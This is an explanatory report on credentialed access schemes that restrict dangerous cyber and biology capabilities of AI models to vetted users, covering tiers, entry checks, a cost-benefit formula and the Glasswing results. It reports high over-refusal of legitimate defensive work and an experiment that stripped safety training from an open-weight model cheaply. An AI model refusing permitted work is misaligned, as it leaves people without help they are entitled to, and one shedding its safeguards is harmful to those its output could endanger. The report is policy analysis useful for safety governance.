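# Credentialed access schemes for dangerous AI capabilities and the risk of hidden expertise

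## What credentialed access is and how it came into use

A credentialed access scheme restricts a dangerous AI capability to people or organisations whose identity, affiliation or purpose has been checked. The American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic built such schemes for cybersecurity in 2026, and OpenAI also built one for biology.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how such a scheme works. In its example, a user asks GPT‑5.5, a general-purpose model, to write a proof of concept (a small working demonstration of an attack) for a flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The flaw is already public, and security teams build such demonstrations to confirm that a repair has fixed it. A member of the public who sends this request gets a notice of possible cybersecurity risk and a link for applying to the company's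 access programme. Sometimes the model instead declines to write the attack and offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. A user vetted by OpenAI who sends the same words receives a deliberately vulnerable server, the code that attacks it and a written guide.

If the user then asks for the attack to be run against a live website, GPT‑5.5 refuses even a vetted user. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant that OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stronger verification, builds the tool and tests it on a local server. OpenAI chose these exchanges to show the contrast, so they illustrate the design but don't prove how reliably it works.

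### The basic terms

Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability. It helps security teams repair the flaws, but it can also help criminals exploit them, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges.

The member of the public in the example ran into one of two separate barriers. A refusal is when the model declines a request because it was trained to. A blocking classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and stops those it judges dangerous, even if the model would have complied. A scheme can remove the classifier but leave the refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. For approved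 users, with the system-level blocks removed, the figure was 2.0%. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, which suggests that nearly all of the barrier to these requests came from the model's training.

Blocks played a much larger part in Anthropic's test of its own scheme. The company gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, and varied the safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, all 50 attempts hit a block at the first prompt when the user had no special access. With permission for defensive work, 46 hit a block at some point and four succeeded. With permission for authorised attack simulations, none hit a block and the model completed 34. Each company tested its own product. Both tests concentrate on attack techniques, so they don't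 show how often an ordinary defensive request gets through.

Each of those permissions is an access tier, a level within a scheme with its own entry conditions and limits. Anthropic's programme has one tier for defence, one for authorised attack simulation and one for testing systems such as power grids, where a mistake could endanger lives. OpenAI says that verified defenders in its programme get more permissive tools in return for accepting stronger verification and oversight.

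The gatekeeper is whoever decides on admission. This can be a company, a government or an independent body, but in the programmes of 2026 it is mostly the company that built the model. The United States government and Anthropic jointly vet applicants for the company's highest tier, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 states that it does not create mandatory licensing of AI models, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*.

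An approved user is a person or organisation that the gatekeeper admits (or a licensed operator, where a law or a public body grants the admission). An excluded practitioner is someone who has a legitimate professional use for the capability but has not been admitted. For example, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approved users can also be excluded, when their approval does not cover the work they want to do. Some researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's lower tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

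### Release, withholding and the ground between

A developer with a dangerous new AI capability could release it to everyone. The most complete form of release is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. No one can then limit the model's use. Users can retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

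Complete withholding, the opposite course, keeps the capability from everyone outside the company, including attackers and hospitals that want to test their own networks. Withholding tends to be temporary. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, as Axios reported, and released it the following month.

A developer can also release a model to everyone in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT‑2, an early text generator. It published the smaller versions first because it thought they would be less useful for things like fake news. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that this is a blunt method, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Staged release also gives all users the same version at the same time, whether they are honest or not.

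Credentialed access sorts users by who they are, so two people can have different capabilities on the same day. It can still be a stage on the way to general release, which is how Anthropic presented its first scheme. The company gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that maintain important software, while it worked on safeguards that would let it offer the same level of capability to the public. This gave the organisations a head start, a period in which approved users have a capability that others cannot yet obtain. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) implied that the head start would last roughly 6 to 12 months. The company expected many other developers to have models of the same class within that time, and thought that some might release them without protection against misuse. If that forecast is right, the scheme does little more than give the organisations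 time for repairs.

### Why developers began to ask who is asking

Refusals and classifiers control what a model may answer. Dual-use requests are hard to handle this way because the wording does not reveal what the sender will do with the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer may send before repairing a product or an intruder before breaking into one. A filter based only on those words must treat both senders alike, so a strict setting denies the programmer help and a loose one gives it to the intruder. Adding that the work is authorised helps little, since anyone can type that. OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have created friction for good-faith work.

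Better filters would reduce the problem, but developers do not claim to have them. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capability. It said such safeguards must be both strong and precise because people can use the same skill to repair or to destroy.

Removing the dangerous skill from the model looks no easier. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that such removal has so far been technically hard to achieve and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Their plan includes restricting dangerous models to vetted groups of users and vetted uses, alongside refusal training and monitoring.

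Verifying users gives an AI provider information that a request alone doesn't contain. A bank's security team and an anonymous account may send the same request, and a provider that knows who is asking can answer them differently. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI as focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

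Identity is only indirect evidence of intent. An employee of an approved firm can turn dishonest, and a thief can take over an approved account. OpenAI therefore requires approved users to protect their logins against phishing, and it still blocks some of their requests, including those for help with stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. Providers still have to decide what the model may answer, and now they have to do so for each tier.

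### From structured access to the programmes of 2026

The idea is older than these programmes. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, described structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets users do certain things with it without giving them a copy. He starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Withholding parts of the file is a poor way to control use. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, worried about offensive output and published a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which then let them use it without restriction.

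Someone who controls the tool has finer choices. Shevlane divides them into controls on use (who may use the system, for what, and how) and controls that stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or reproducing the model. His main example was GPT‑3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, which only approved users could reach, and only through the company's servers. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and it could watch for violations and cut off users who committed them. Shevlane also mentioned tiered access for different types of user. Credentialed access develops the "who" part of his scheme, but it depends on the rest because checking identities does little once the model's file is in circulation.

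OpenAI announced that it would set up a trusted partner system for security work late in 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported. The main steps since then are these:

- 5 February 2026: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, alongside its GPT‑5.3‑Codex model.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives Claude Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others so that they can test their own products first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic counts roughly 50 initial partners, and in June it adds about 150 organisations.
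- 16 April: OpenAI introduces GPT‑Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* describes a preview for qualified business customers in the United States only. Eligible organisations elsewhere can apply from 11 September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).
- 7 May: OpenAI opens GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. Its cyber models later come under a wider programme, Daybreak, which OpenAI divides on 10 August into two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced research and authorised attacks.
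- 6 October: Anthropic merges Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* records. The merged programme has three tiers.
- 30 October: OpenAI releases GPT‑Rosalind‑6 to approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.
- 5 November: OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model for finding and testing exploitable flaws. It goes first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow over the coming weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

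The programmes have widened over time, though the strongest new cyber model again went to a small group first. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that GPT‑Rosalind‑6 has the same parameters as GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's main public model, with no added training. The two differ only in the limits on their answers and in who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT‑Rosalind‑6 refused 9.4% of questions, against 29.2% for Astra. The previous GPT‑Rosalind had refused only 1.8%, so a newer model for approved users is not always more permissive.

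Anyone designing or judging such a scheme faces three questions. The first is whether it gives defenders the capability and keeps it from attackers while rival developers and open-weight models catch up. The second is whether it concentrates power in the hands of the gatekeeper and the users it admits. Shevlane called this "an obvious criticism" in 2022 and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. The third is whether excluded practitioners lose their knowledge as expertise gathers among approved users, or inside a model, where outsiders can neither check it nor learn it.

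## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

Restricting a capability makes sense only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the help it withholds. A gatekeeper can work this out in four steps:

1. Name the harmful task.
2. Measure how much the model adds to what attackers can already get.
3. Estimate what defenders lose if they cannot use it.
4. Estimate how long the restriction will hold before attackers get the same capability elsewhere.

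### The task, the attackers and the defenders

The restricted task has to be narrow, because "hacking" covers skills that defenders need to different degrees. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. A programmer repairing a product mostly needs to know where the flaw is, so a gatekeeper can restrict writing attacks and leave searching for flaws more open. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), anyone may use its public models to find and fix flaws in their own source code, but simulating an attack requires approval.

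The next step is to compare what an attacker can do with the model to what the same attacker can do with existing hacking tools and other companies' models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, restricting flaw-finding takes little away from attackers.

The harm to defenders depends on which of them a scheme excludes. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, the fix protects all of the system's users, so a scheme can keep much of the defensive benefit by admitting a few such companies. But hospitals, schools and water utilities also have to defend their own networks, often with few security staff. If a scheme excludes these organizations and attackers then get a similar model elsewhere, the organizations will face stronger attacks without better tools to defend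 themselves.

### How developers set the trigger

Developers start from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger controls. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones.

In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

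In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as having High cybersecurity capability as a precaution. In September, it classified GPT‑6 Astra as Critical, its first model at that level in cybersecurity.

A model can be below a developer's threshold and still be dangerous enough to restrict. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB‑1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB‑2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB‑2, but said that without its safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

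These thresholds measure danger, but deciding what to restrict also requires estimating how much harm a restriction would prevent. For example, OpenAI's High level in biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The advantage of a fixed baseline is that the bar does not rise just because everyone's models have become more dangerous. But a model can then count as High even if attackers can already get the same help from a free download, and restricting it would prevent little harm.

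Toh and Jain (2026) propose a broader test in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use together with its safety record. They then assign the system to the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. If a company offers a model for teaching, but the model can work for long periods with authority to act on other systems, its autonomy pushes it towards the tier for vetted organisations despite its declared use.

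The rule is cautious and easy to apply, but none of its four ratings covers what defenders lose from restricted access or how soon rivals will match the capability. A gatekeeper who followed only this rule could keep restricting a capability after attackers had obtained it elsewhere.

### Three degrees of restriction

Differential access is the strategy of shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It is based on the idea that withholding a capability from everyone also does damage, because some attackers will steal, build or download a model anyway. It has three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

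Promoting access suits lower-risk capabilities, especially those that open-weight models already match. The developer opens the capability to everyone and helps important defenders adopt it, for instance by paying start-ups to build security tools for power and water companies. The drawback is that nobody oversees most of the use.

Managed access suits medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities. The developer sorts users into tiers by how well they can protect the tool and how many other people their work protects. An operating system maker might get a nearly unrestricted model. An independent researcher might get one that writes a proof of concept but will not plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. This takes a lot of administration and can favour large organisations that have the staff to meet the conditions.

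Denying access by default suits the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders are given access. The developer or a government can still help others by running the model on their behalf. For example, it could stage a realistic attack on a hospital's network and share the results with the hospital without giving it access to the model.

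A developer can choose between the three approaches using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The scale runs from no skill, through apprentice and expert, to the skill of a well-resourced state. A model that works at apprentice level in one area and at state level in another should count as state level, because attackers will use whatever it does best.

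Glasswing began close to denial by default, with access limited to about 50 organisations. The tiers that Anthropic introduced six months later, in October, look more like managed access. The skills involved were no less dangerous by then, but a strict limit achieves less as other models gain similar skills.

### A worked example

A simple formula brings the four steps together. Suppose that open release would let attackers do harm H each month and bring defenders a benefit B each month. A restriction removes a share a of the harm and a share d of the benefit. It lasts L months and costs F in total to set up and run. Compared with open release, the gain is:

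L(aH − dB) − F

The following numbers are invented. Let H be $100 million and B $80 million. The restriction stops 60% of the harm and withholds 40% of the benefit, and the scheme costs $150 million. Each month it prevents $60 million of harm and costs defenders $32 million of benefit, a balance of $28 million in its favour. Whether it pays depends on how long it lasts:

| Months until attackers catch up (L) | Gain in millions of dollars |
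|---|---|
| 4 | −38 |
| 5 | −10 |
| 6 | +18 |
| 7 | +46 |
| 10 | +130 |

The scheme breaks even after about 5.4 months (150 divided by 28). A gatekeeper who looked only at the monthly balance would approve it in every row of the table, including the two where it loses money.

The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If slow vetting raises the withheld share of the benefit from 40% to 60%, the monthly balance falls to $12 million and the scheme takes 12.5 months to break even. If the gatekeeper instead halves the scheme's cost, the scheme breaks even in only 2.7 months. So when the time is short, a scheme has to be cheap and admit people quickly.

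The formula leaves out what happens after month L. Software makers who repair flaws during the head start remain protected when attackers catch up. If those repairs are worth S, the gain becomes L(aH − dB) − F + S. In the four-month case, S has to exceed $38 million for the gain to be positive. S should include only repairs that would have come too late under open release, because open release would also have given defenders the model.

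### How long a restriction lasts

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated L for cybersecurity by comparing two recent open-weight models, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro, with the best closed ones. The open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The invented scheme above would have produced a net benefit across the whole 2025 range, but it produces a net loss at the short end of the new range.

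When an open-weight model catches up with frontier models, attackers face very few obstacles to using the capability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that the open models are much cheaper to run. Disabling their safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2‑Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing.

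The gap is wider for some tasks than for others. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM‑5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. A restriction on writing difficult attacks may therefore last longer than one on finding flaws, and a gatekeeper should estimate L separately for each.

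Other closed models can also end a head start, and for a single flaw this can happen long before open-weight models catch up in general. In June, Anthropic expected other developers to reach the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By November, it was planning for rivals to find individual flaws much sooner. From January 2027, it will give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details, down from 90. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports the company's reasoning that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

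Approved users don't get the whole of L either, because they have to wait for approval. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that applications for authorised attack testing take a few weeks. If open-weight models are five months behind and an organisation is approved after two months, its head start is three months.

AISI's cyber estimate does not cover biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models, based on outside data. It also found that models outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting and at writing protocols in chemistry and biology. But neither finding shows how far open-weight models lag on the steps that matter for a weapon, so a gatekeeper should not apply the cyber estimate to biology.

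The rest of the calculation also differs in biology. The main fear is a rare catastrophe, so H is a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and a modest error in the probability can change the result. If H is large, even a short delay could be worth a lot. But a head start probably leaves less lasting protection, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

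### What Glasswing's head start bought

Glasswing is the largest test so far of what defenders do with a head start. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, as CNA reported. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico reported more than 9,300 patches.

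The partners' figures come from a survey that produced 33 reports. According to ETV Bharat, the organisations classified their findings differently, and fewer than half gave a number of patches, often because repairs were still under way. Dividing the patches by the flaws gives about 7%, but the missing counts mean this is not a repair rate.

Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. About 200 organisations had joined by June, so assuming that the partners that did not respond found as much as those that did gives a factor of roughly five or six. The non-respondents may well have found less, because an organisation with impressive results has more reason to report them.

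Outsiders can't check most of this. Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. There is some indirect evidence that flaws are being fixed. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. This fits the claim that partners are fixing flaws faster, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws Mythos found.

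Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to check because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the results. On 2 November it showed 37,966 candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws produced by Claude, counted before anyone checks them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. The maintainers of the affected projects had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 flaws, about one for every eight reports.

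In May, maintainers had patched 97 flaws out of 1,596 reports, or about one in sixteen, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The share is growing, but most of the reported flaws remain open. Anthropic also cautions that a patch protects only the users who install it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since September, while findings grew by nearly 12,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and found that VulnCheck had used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The figure of 629 is the better measure of repair because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells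 vulnerability data.

VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the findings are better supported. Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates as valid. Severity ratings also tend to fall when people check them. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical. The figure of 33,000 high or critical flaws, which combines the partners' findings with Anthropic's own, may be an overestimate for the same reason.

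Wrong reports waste defenders' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By VulnCheck's count, the curl project had rejected 19 of the 34 public reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic says it does not have enough people to validate its findings. It has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, leaving them to do the checking.

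KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search for flaws and checks every finding before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. That figure is also self-reported, but it suggests that maintainers do fix flaws when the reports are few and reliable.

VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited only two. The rate is similar for other flaws discovered by AI (14 of 1,061) and for vulnerabilities in general, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had used their head start well, because attackers gain little from a flaw that has already been repaired. The exploitation rate therefore can't show whether the restriction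 worked or was unnecessary.

The repair figures are more useful to a gatekeeper, because only a repaired flaw adds to S. In open-source software, flaws are now found faster than they are checked and fixed. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure such software. Because attackers are only a few months from catching up, paying people to check and repair flaws will probably protect more users than admitting more organisations to look for them.

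## Deciding who qualifies and checking who they are

After deciding what to restrict, a gatekeeper has to decide whom to admit. It needs rules for who qualifies and checks on whether each applicant does. These checks resemble the know-your-customer checks that banks run before opening an account. OpenAI uses a commercial identity-verification company, Persona, to check the businesses that apply for its cyber programme.

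### The entry rules in force

The table shows the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI had published by early December 2026. The rules for GPT‑Rosalind come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and the application form, *Request access*. Several permissions concern penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner authorises to find its weaknesses.

| Scheme | Who may apply | What applicants must show | What it permits | Review time |
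|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Photo ID, plus business registration for organisations; a description of their security work; basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, for up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of professional testing, staff background checks and stricter security | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
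| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, for up to 25 users | The Red Team security conditions, plus single sign-on (one company login for all services) and managed devices with malware protection; authority to test critical systems; a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Penetration tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | No target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Individuals: a paid plan, a physical security key and proof of identity. Businesses: a business check and a suitability review | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None stated |
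| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Suitability for this tier, which OpenAI assesses separately | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research, with specialised cyber models | None stated |
| OpenAI, GPT‑Rosalind | Organisations with a business contract; laboratories at US universities | Organisations: research with a public benefit, internal oversight, controlled access, and ID | Everyday research (Discovery tier) or frontier biology (Research tier) | None stated |
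| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Not listed | Mythos models for life sciences research | Not listed |

The life sciences programme in the last row is the least documented. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites researchers to apply but lists no entry conditions. In August, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was setting up such a programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

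All three of Anthropic's cyber tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for security work, and they differ in which requests the safeguards block. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models have relaxed safeguards. Its GPT‑6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users, and only Daybreak Red relaxes them. So a freelance researcher can get Anthropic's strongest cyber model with fewer blocks on defensive work, while OpenAI offers the same person fewer refusals only on earlier models, such as GPT‑6 Sol.

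Review times have changed since Anthropic merged its programmes. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. It now aims to answer Defense applicants in two days, but Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. An organisation that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits, which makes the delay less disruptive.

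Even two days is too long for an organisation that is already under attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio recalls that staff responding to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, could not use frontier models. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes that gap. However, it can only help organisations that apply before they need it.

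### Organisations and individuals

Anthropic admits independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws for a reward) to Defense Access, but not to Red Team Access. It gives no reason, but one may be that most of the entry conditions for Red Team Access assume an employer. An organisation must confirm that it runs background checks and that its testers use company accounts and work on devices it controls. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, must also confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance.

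These conditions depend on having someone else to supervise the tester. A freelancer can buy a security key, but needs another person to run a background check on him. The gatekeeper can also hold an organisation responsible if its tester misuses the model. OpenAI likewise reserves Daybreak Red for businesses, although it says some individuals have access as exceptions.

The rule still draws the line by legal form, and this doesn't always match the risk. Anthropic accepts a small testing firm with no formal accreditation if it has all of the following:

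- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in attack techniques
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Two freelancers who founded a company last year may therefore qualify together, even though neither could qualify alone with the same certificates and clients. The second tester adds some supervision, but the two could agree to misuse the model.

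In biology, OpenAI requires an institution at every level. A university laboratory without a contract can apply for GPT‑Rosalind through its lead researcher, but a biologist without an employer cannot get access. This requirement is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity. Most useful biology needs a laboratory, so the rule excludes few people who could put a model's answers to good use. In cybersecurity, a skilled person can find software flaws alone with only a computer.

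### Qualifications, track records and purposes

A professional certificate shows that an applicant has a skill, but a criminal can have the same skill. A track record also shows how the applicant has used that skill. For example, when someone reports a new software flaw, the public catalogue of flaws (CVE) can credit them by name. The credit is some evidence of honesty as well as ability, because a person who reports a flaw gives up the chance to exploit it in secret or sell it to someone who will.

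Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in a security firm's own name as evidence when the firm applies for Red Team Access, though the credit doesn't guarantee approval. This evidence is probably getting weaker. AI models now find flaws in large numbers, so an attacker could report a few minor ones to earn a credit and keep the valuable ones secret.

Judging applicants by their track records also favours established firms. A new company has no past clients, and a bank's internal team may never have published anything. Anthropic reduces this problem for in-house teams by accepting certificates, public research or a redacted report of an internal test. A team that works in secret can use certificates or the redacted report.

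A gatekeeper can also judge applicants by what they plan to do. OpenAI has a lower biology tier that relaxes the safeguards on its ordinary models. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant's research purpose must fit the mission of its institution. An approved organisation may use the models only for the work described in its application.

Asking applicants for a purpose is useful even though they can invent one, because a reviewer can compare it with what the organisation is publicly known to do. OpenAI also treats false information in the application as a serious breach, so it can enforce the contract against an applicant who lies. Customers other than some government bodies must also cover the costs of third-party claims if someone misuses their access. This gives a university or a drug company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but gives almost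 none to a front company with no assets.

Anthropic's approval for a tier covers only work to protect an organisation's own systems. A firm that works for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work, which is all the client receives. A small hospital could therefore benefit without applying to the programme itself.

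In October, Anthropic wrote that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because such work carries a higher risk that the capability will be passed on or repurposed. It also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that the applicant could be compelled to share its access.

### The checks, step by step

Suppose a firm with six employees applies for Red Team Access. Anthropic's rules lead to five checks, each stopping a different kind of false applicant.

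1. **Identity document.** The person who applies shows a passport or another government photo ID. Anthropic wants the physical document and may ask for a live selfie. This stops someone who has only a picture of a stolen passport.
2. **Institutional affiliation.** The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and an administrator of its account submits the application. This makes it harder for an outsider or a former employee to borrow the firm's name. It doesn't show that the firm is more than a front.
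3. **Professional certificate.** The firm provides links to public registers where a reviewer can look up its accreditation or its testers' certificates. The names have to match. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, because the applicant controls both.
4. **Stated project.** The firm describes its security work and how it will use the model. The reviewer can compare this with the services that the firm advertises and with its past reports.
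5. **Security controls.** The firm declares that it meets the tier's conditions, such as background checks and devices under its control.

The last check mixes strong and weak evidence. Anthropic's software can test some of the technical settings, and it keeps a workspace inactive until they are correct. The software can't verify whether the firm checked its employees' backgrounds, so Anthropic relies on the firm's word for that.

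OpenAI shares the vetting of business customers with an outside company, Persona. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that a business first fills in a form, and Persona then verifies the business through a Know Your Business check. OpenAI itself then assesses whether the business is suitable, and decides separately about Blue and Red.

Honest applicants can fail because of the gatekeeper's mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification of individual Daybreak Blue users and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited these users to apply again, but did not promise to readmit them. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an applicant who has done nothing wrong may not know what to correct.

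The checks also require applicants to give up some privacy. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, Daybreak applicants must be willing to share extended personal information. OpenAI then holds their names together with a record of the security problems they ask about, which would be valuable to a thief.

### Matching the check to the topic

Anthropic and OpenAI approve users for a whole tier. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a finer-grained system in which each group of sensitive topics, called a content category, has its own entry condition.

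In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, CRISPR gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. Suppose a user asks which features of these proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. The system would identify the answer's category and check whether the user has the certificate. If not, it would ask the user to get verified first.

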